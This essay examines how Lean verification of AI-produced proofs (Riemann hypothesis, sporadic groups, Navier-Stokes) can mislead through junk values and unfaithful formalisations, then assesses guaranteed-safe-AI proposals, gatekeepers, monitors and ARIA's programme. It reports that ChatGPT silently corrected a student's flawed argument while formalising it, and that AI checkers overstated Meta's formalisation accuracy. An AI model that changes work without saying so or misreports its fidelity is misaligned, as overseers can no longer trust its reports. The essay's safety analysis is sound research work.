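Buzzard's tests for AI-written code are four questions. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) later applied them as criteria:

1. Is the formal statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Is the proof valid according to several checkers?

Computers can answer the last three questions, though this can take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. Compiling the code took a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A person who understands both the mathematics and Lean has to answer the first question.

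On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers with new results from many areas of mathematics. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard still considers this impressive. For many of the other papers, nobody had yet worked through the four questions, though Buzzard had no reason to expect bad answers.

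In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman objects to people treating these problems as solved on the day of the release. Friedman believes results that Lean has checked, but regards trusting Lean as an appeal to authority that can't replace studying a proof oneself. This is a good reason to keep studying proofs, but a weaker reason to doubt a particular theorem, at least once all four questions have good answers.

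### One line for the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read, but the statement it proves is one line long.

The Riemann zeta function ζ maps complex numbers to complex numbers. Its value is 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½. In Lean's library Mathlib, the formal statement is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not a negative even number and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½.

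The condition s ≠ 1 is needed because of how Lean handles functions. Mathematically, ζ has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value for every input, so Mathlib fills such gaps with "junk values", such as 0 for 1/0. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll explain in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) that the junk value of ζ(1) is a by-product of earlier choices in the construction. Loeffler's first formal version of the Riemann hypothesis did not exclude s = 1, so it would have been trivially false if ζ(1) had happened to be 0, since the real part of 1 is not ½. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) imagines an AI announcing a disproof of the hypothesis that is too long for anyone to understand and amounts to ζ(1) = 0.

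The junk value is about −0.977, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, so the condition makes no difference. The same page removes the other conditions one at a time to see what each excludes. Alpöge's release also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ, and uses its own statements about them rather than Mathlib's. Two of these statements cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. They would be false if they allowed real part 0, because one L-function equals ζ(s)(1 − 2⁻ˢ), which is 0 whenever 2ˢ = 1, and infinitely many values of s with real part 0 satisfy that equation. A reader has about twenty lines to check, including those for the L-functions.

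In a library with millions of lines, a familiar name could refer to something else. Members of the Lean community therefore put the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files used in the build were identical to the official ones. Another audit, *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), wrote the statement out in full, without using Mathlib's name for it, and derived it from Alpöge's theorem.

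Readers also need to check which axioms a proof uses, because the formal statement doesn't show them. Alpöge's main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) puts its definitions and statements in four files that import only Mathlib, but several of its Lean proofs assume as an extra axiom that a computer search returns "true". The paper discloses this assumption.

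### Thousands of lines for the finite simple groups

Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. A classification theorem places every finite simple group either in one of several infinite families or among 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formally verified proof.

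Knowing what Axiom's system proved takes much more reading here. According to Buzzard, the file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-written library called Tau Ceti. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including definitions of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib does not yet have. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

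Buzzard writes that the strongest evidence that the formal statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. If the code defined the wrong group in place of a sporadic one, the real sporadic group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. Axiom would then normally have no proof, provided the theory is consistent and Lean's kernel is correct. But this argument rules out only missing groups. If a definition accidentally covered far too many groups, the theorem would be easier to prove and Lean would still accept it.

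Specialists could test for this by proving in Lean that each of the 26 definitions describes one simple group with the right number of elements, which is 7,920 for the smallest. They could also read the 5,600 lines, which would be tedious but possible. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem in geometry, depends on even more code, with over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

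### The written and formal proofs about Navier-Stokes

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can develop a singularity in finite time, and published both a paper and a Lean version. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the model GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours formalising and verifying the proof.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the two versions do not contain the same argument. It distinguishes two tasks that people call autoformalisation (automatic translation into a formal language). In the first, somebody has already translated the theorem's statement, and the AI must find a Lean proof of it, using the written proof as a guide. In the second, the AI must translate every definition, statement and argument faithfully. Lean can confirm success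 only at the first task.

Suppose a student wants to prove that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The student factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that both factors are non-negative. The factorisation is wrong, since it should be (x − 1)²(x + 1), and so is the assertion, since x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to turn this argument into Lean, it used the correct factorisation without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the resulting proof even though the student's argument was wrong.

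The Navier-Stokes proof has two known mismatches between the paper and its Lean version. The first is in a step that expands a function into waves and divides each wave by a number that may be small. The paper bounds m derivatives of the result using m + 4 derivatives of the original function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is a weaker result. The second is in an argument that two solutions must be equal. The paper bounds a pressure term using only the local size of the difference between the solutions, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference changes. Neither bound follows easily from the other.

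Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, and the first mismatch does not suggest that it is. The division can enlarge a wave of frequency k by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives enlarges it by up to |k|ᵐ. If the original function has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. That leaves terms of size 1/|k|³, which have a finite sum over all frequencies in two dimensions, so the paper's bound holds. The Lean proof requires one more derivative because it sums 1/|k|⁴ instead.

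They also accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, so the dispute matters mainly to people who want to learn from the written proof or reuse its lemmas. They are right that these readers need ordinary peer review. Their abstract goes further and warns that this kind of checking "may offer no confidence" in the written argument. That is true of the student's factorisation, but a lemma in the paper gains some support when Lean has checked a slightly weaker version of it.

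OpenAI does not appear to have replied as of early December 2026. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026), a paper that discusses the dispute, points out that the m + 4 mismatch can be found just by comparing the two statements, which is much easier than comparing whole arguments.

Even when a formal statement matches the official text of a problem, people can disagree about whether that problem was worth solving, and a proof checker cannot settle this. In OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof, the fluid starts at rest and moves only because an outside force pushes it. The official description of the million-dollar prize problem allows such a force in statements C and D, which OpenAI says it has proved. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole", which is probably this freedom to choose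 the force. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

### Ambiguity and the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for mistranslations, which they summarise by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem". They imagine a textbook passage about a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients, chosen from a long list. In the passage, N is the smallest natural number n for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ, and r = 1/(N + 1). The passage then states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

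The algebra is trivial, but N may not exist, because the equation may have a solution for every n. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the remark then has no faithful translation, so an AI should refuse to translate it. They prove that if k is at least 9, no algorithm can decide for every p whether N exists, even with a hypothetical device that solves the halting problem.

The proof uses a theorem from the solution of Hilbert's tenth problem, which is about whether equations have whole-number solutions. For every program, there is a polynomial p such that p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. So N exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. Someone with the imaginary device could try the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would eventually find such an input if there were one. But if the program halts on every input, this search never ends,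 and the theorem shows that no cleverer method always works. More complicated definitions of N lead to ever harder questions, without limit.

Incompleteness applies here because these questions are undecidable, so every sound theory that can express them leaves some of them unsettled. But like Rice's theorem, this result rules out only a method that works in every case, so it matters little to a reader checking one statement. For example, a similar question came up about the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis at s = 1, and a short calculation settled it.

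A translator also doesn't need to know whether N exists. It could translate the remark as "there is a smallest such n, and r = 1/(n + 1) satisfies the identity". If N does not exist, this translation is false, and if nobody knows whether N exists, it remains unproved. Mathematicians write open conjectures in Lean without knowing whether they are true. Bastounis and colleagues get their result by requiring the translator to determine whether the text's hidden assumption is true, which is much harder than stating it. A translator that may answer "I don't know" avoids the problem, as a sound verifier does, and they accept that a trustworthy translator would often have to give that answer.

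Their example does show a practical risk in translating claims into Lean. Take p = x₁ + x₂ − n, for which x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution, so N does not exist. Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 for an empty set. A careless translation therefore gives N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity. The 0 is another junk value, and a reader can guard against it by asking for a proof that N exists.

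### Why a formal proof cannot close the gap

Suppose someone doubts that a formal statement S expresses the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician could write a second version, S′, and prove in Lean that the two are equivalent, but the doubter can then question S′. Lean can compare S only with other formal statements, not with the informal claim mathematicians have in mind.

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) discusses a well-known case of the same kind, the Church-Turing thesis that Turing machines can compute exactly what people informally call computable. Logicians have proved that several formal definitions of computability are equivalent, but they cannot prove that any of them captures the informal idea, because a proof would first need a formal definition of that idea. They accept the thesis because the definitions agree and nobody has proposed a serious counterexample.

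The gap between a formal statement and the intended claim is unrelated to incompleteness. The theory of the real numbers that covers the ACAS Xu networks is complete, yet it cannot be used to determine whether a particular interval of angles captures what a pilot means by "directly ahead", and adding axioms would not change that.

### Catching a wrong statement

The gap is easier to manage when a statement uses only definitions that many people already rely on. Experts have examined Mathlib's definition of ζ, and other work builds on it, so a serious mistake would probably have caused problems in that work. The library's version also matters. Luke Sernau of Anthropic released a shorter proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 76,000 lines long, that uses a different version of Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland quotes Sutherland as saying that nobody had formally checked that the definitions in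 the two versions are equivalent.

Independent restatements help for a similar reason. If two people formalize a claim separately and then try to prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent, a slip in one will usually make the proof fail. This works less well if one person copies the other, or if both make the same mistake, such as forgetting that 0 is a natural number in Lean.

Another method is to test what the statement implies. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture. For every even number n from 6 upwards, the real conjecture requires two odd primes p and q with p + q = n. The misleading version requires p + q − n = 0, which looks equivalent. But when Lean subtracts natural numbers, it returns 0 if the answer would be negative, so the primes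 3 and 3 satisfy the condition for every n. The proof passed all six kernel checks, correctly, since the formal statement is true. Testing n = 20 reveals the mismatch, because 3 and 3 satisfy the formal condition but don't add up to 20.

Asking another AI to compare the formal and informal versions takes less human effort, but it has failed badly at least once. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but Jack McCarthy, quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, examined that book and could not find any that had been formalised accurately.

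An expert can usually recognise a wrong definition of a prime number or a zero of ζ, because mathematicians agree on what these are. Engineers who want to prove that a machine will not harm anyone have no agreed definition of harm to compare theirs with.

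## Proposals to prove AI safe in the physical world

Some researchers still hope to prove that AI systems will not cause harm, at least for systems designed with a proof in mind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that tests alone cannot give enough assurance about dangerous systems, and that developers should supply quantitative guarantees.

A proof about a collision-avoidance network or a compression library covers only the program's output. A proof that an AI system will not hurt anyone also has to cover the output's effects, so it needs a mathematical description of the relevant part of the world.

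### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes what may happen after each action in each state of the world. The specification assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each pair of AI system and world model, such as the probability that nobody comes to harm. The verifier calculates this number or proves a bound on it.

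For each state and action, the world model may give a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the verifier must allow for all of them. If the model gives a pump a 1% to 3% chance of failing each day, the verifier has to use 3%, which means a risk of up to 26% over ten days. The model can represent human behaviour in a similar way, as a set of things people might do, without predicting which they will do.

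Dalrymple and colleagues also accept verifiers that never finish but keep improving their estimates. Such a verifier might never establish whether the risk is within the permitted limit if the true risk exactly equals that limit, as with the exact ties in sigmoid networks.

Whatever the verifier proves is relative to the world model, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the remaining risk. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a controller that acts once per second, with ε equal to one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 92% over a day and almost zero over a year. The actual risk may be much lower, since many errors in a model harm nobody. ε cannot be proved and has to be estimated from observation.

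### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) claim in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only path to controlling an AI more capable than people. They want hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys agreed rules. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark explains that "provable" here means that the laws of physics make a given harm impossible.

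Tegmark and Omohundro base part of their case on Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof for any statement that is true in every structure satisfying the axioms. They add that even the largest computers have finitely many states. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

This is correct for a fully described finite machine, but only because one can in principle check every state it reaches, which doesn't require the completeness theorem.

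The conclusion is false without a limit on the number of states. If ZFC is consistent, the valve controller built from the 215-state machine is a counterexample. By the completeness theorem, there is a structure in which the valve opens, but only after a nonstandard number of steps, which no attacker can wait for.

The argument is also weaker for physical devices. If the axioms about a device do not imply that it is safe, they may omit a relevant fact, such as the highest voltage its power supply can deliver. The lack of a proof is a good reason to look for a flaw, but it doesn't show that the device has one.

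Dalrymple and colleagues do not discuss Gödel's theorems, the halting problem or Rice's theorem. Omohundro, in *All of Steve_Omohundro's Comments + Replies*, answers the objection based on the halting problem by saying that "we don't need to verify general software", because designers can build systems that are possible to verify. Omohundro also argues that even if nobody can predict what an intelligent system will do, one can still prove that it stays within certain constraints.

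Both answers are right, for the same reason that proof-carrying code works. But requiring proofs means doing without every useful system that lacks one, which could be a large loss. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks. An AI would learn a skill with a network, and then it or another AI would rewrite the skill as ordinary code with a proof. They argue that this need not reduce performance, because a network's advantage lies in learning rather than in running. They give no example of a large language model converted this way. One commenter told Omohundro that requiring proofs for every dangerous use would be "cripplingly uncompetitive".

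### A DNA synthesiser that refuses certain orders

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with easier tasks, including DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A synthesiser builds a strand of DNA from four chemical bases in the sequence a customer requests. In the simplest design, a program refuses any request that contains a sequence from a forbidden list.

Proving this program correct should be easy. A suitable loop invariant is that no position checked so far starts a forbidden sequence. The list and the orders have limited length, so incompleteness is no obstacle. The proof doesn't need a world model, because the program refuses the same orders whatever the world is like.

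A claim about the DNA that leaves the machine needs more assumptions:

| Assumption | Type | Possible support |
|---|---|---|
| The program refuses every order containing a listed sequence | mathematical | proof about the code |
| The processor runs the program correctly | mathematical for the design, empirical for the actual chip | proof about the design, inspection of the chip |
| The chemistry produces the sequence that the program approved | empirical | measured error rates |
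| The sensors report the machine's real condition | empirical | calibration, comparison of several sensors |
| Nobody can bypass the program undetected | mathematical for a stated class of attacks, empirical for whether real attacks belong to it | proof about the design, attempted break-ins |
| The list covers the pathogens and their dangerous variants | empirical | biological research |
| Refusing these sequences is enough to count as "safe" | value judgement | public debate |

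The chemistry rules out certainty. If the machine occasionally adds a wrong base, it could in principle turn an approved order into a forbidden sequence. A proof can bound the probability of this, which may be extremely small, but the bound depends on measured error rates.

Sensors raise a similar problem. If two sensors each fail once in a thousand uses, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million uses. If a power cut can disable both, the rate of joint failure may be as high as one in a thousand. No calculation can show that the failures of real sensors are independent.

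Tampering is harder still, because an attacker looks for whatever the model leaves out. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack that hides a capacitor in a chip during manufacture. A rare instruction slowly charges the capacitor until it opens a backdoor. A proof about the chip's logic would not cover this, since the capacitor isn't in the design. Tegmark and Omohundro propose devices that use many sensors to detect tampering and then erase their own cryptographic keys, and they hope for proofs that such a device detects every physically possible attack. Omohundro accepts that any security claim holds only against a specified class of attackers.

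Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious AI system that would refuse anything harmful, whether or not it is on a list. It would verify that a sequence's risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound. Its world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease. They concede that even a perfect model of physics could not determine whether a molecule is toxic to people, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure.

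It would also need a definition of harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues offer one. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default utility, which represents what is normal. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a synthesiser refuses to make a gene therapy, and the patient ends up with a utility of 0.5 instead of 0.9. The refusal harms the patient if the default is 0.7, but not if it is 0.5. The definition is exact, but people still have to choose the default. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting point.

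### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson criticised both proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, quotes and answers the main objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Dickson mainly argues that the proofs will be about simplified and uncertain models of the world, and that nobody can collect all the data needed to describe the world's starting state. Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, if a model specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, a proof based on that limit is valid whether the real temperature is 20 or 49. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows everything that can really happen and perhaps more.

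This is a good answer to the demand for complete data, but whether the model allows everything that can happen is an empirical question. Loosening the model's limits makes it more likely to do so, but designers can then prove less. A model that allows any temperature is certainly sound but almost useless. A critic in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* considers it laughable to expect models that are both sound and informative. That view seems too pessimistic for a simple heating system but may well be right for a city full of people.

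In Ammann's biological example, a computer would model only a tiny patch of a human cell's membrane and check whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter the cell. This would take far less computation than simulating a whole body, which Dickson had argued was necessary to predict a virus's effects. The check is cautious, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. But it is narrower than a prediction of a virus's effects and would not cover a virus that attacks crops, for example. Its predictions about how proteins interact would also need testing. Ammann acknowledges that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

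Dalrymple and colleagues also argued that adequate world models must be possible, because an AI that can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans must be able to predict the world well. This doesn't follow, because such an AI needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, and can correct mistakes along the way, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might choose.

Dickson also objects that supporters promise certainty where engineers can offer only estimates. Ammann calls this a false choice, since one can prove that a probability is at most 1%. Dickson's objection applies better to Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, which describes harm as provably impossible, than to the 2024 paper, which allows bounds on probability from the start. Omohundro later wrote that nobody can prevent physical failures in general, and that the aim should be to bound their probability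 and limit the damage.

The model's level of detail also affects these bounds. Omohundro gave the example of a container ship that lost power and destroyed Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge. A commenter replied that it is impossible to prove from basic physics that a ship will keep its power, but trivial to prove it on a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail. Somebody has to decide which failures to include in a model between these extremes.

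In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the three-part scheme only moves the problem into the world model, and prefers to study specific threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because others can then test the assumptions, though they may still be false.

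Ammann therefore recommends a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup system if they differ. The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. This answers the critic in the comments, who says a real guarantee would make the monitor pointless. In one design, the verifier has to show only that the backup could still recover the system after the next two steps, which is much easier than proving the main controller safe for a year. The monitor must still detect the problem before recovery becomes impossible.

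Dickson's last main objection is that a buyer cannot tell whether the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. A signature can show that a chip holds a certain key, but not that the rest of the machine is built as the proof assumes, so inspections would still be necessary.

Some narrower guarantees avoid most of these difficulties. Dickson points out that engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars without proving that the landing would succeed. Ammann accepts this distinction but argues that secure software alone would be a major gain because it would protect power grids and water supplies from attack.

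### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024. Dalrymple first led its Safeguarded AI programme, which Ammann now directs. ARIA originally planned to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

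In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop new machine-learning methods. ARIA (2025) explained that it would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because it expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

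The tools are meant to let many AI agents build models and proofs together while people review the specifications and assumptions. They include a common language for models that combine software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects to test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. The targets include systems that contain AI agents and code on millions of Android devices.

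The revised plan reports no AI system that already controls physical equipment under a guarantee of this kind. Its main evidence that the approach can work comes from HACMS, an older US military research programme on software, in which verified components such as the seL4 microkernel withstood sustained attacks by testers, including attacks on a manned helicopter. Energy, transport and medical devices are later goals, and the plan's own programme ends in 2027.

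The plan also covers some of the critics' concerns. One of its research questions is now how to assure outsiders that a proof belongs to a particular system. Ammann suggests that verification of climate or economic models may have to check consistency instead of correctness. This is a much weaker goal, since a consistent model can be false.

### Which limit comes first

Computing time usually limits the verifier before incompleteness does. Incompleteness can arise if the world model may contain any program and the guarantee has no time limit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing world models in languages that may be able to express every program. Somebody could then build the valve controller's trap into a world model, but designers have no reason to. A time limit would make it decidable whether the guarantee holds if each step has finitely many possible outcomes, though the number of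 possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

ARIA's more expressive modelling language will make undecidable questions easier to state. But for particular machines, AI may greatly reduce the effort of searching for certificates such as Lyapunov functions.

The first limit on proving AI safe in the physical world is whether the world model is true. A stronger theory or a faster computer cannot reveal a hidden capacitor or an unknown property of a virus. AI has become far better at finding proofs since Dickson wrote, but better proof search doesn't supply missing measurements.

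The specification is easy to write for a list of forbidden sequences but very hard to write for harm in general. The part of the guarantee that fails first therefore depends on the system. For the DNA synthesiser with a fixed list, a proof about the software is feasible, and the guarantee is weakest where it depends on the chemistry and on protection against tampering. For an electrical grid, whose physics engineers understand well, the first obstacle may be the difficulty of verifying a neural controller. For a chatbot, the first obstacle is the specification. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to define safety formally.
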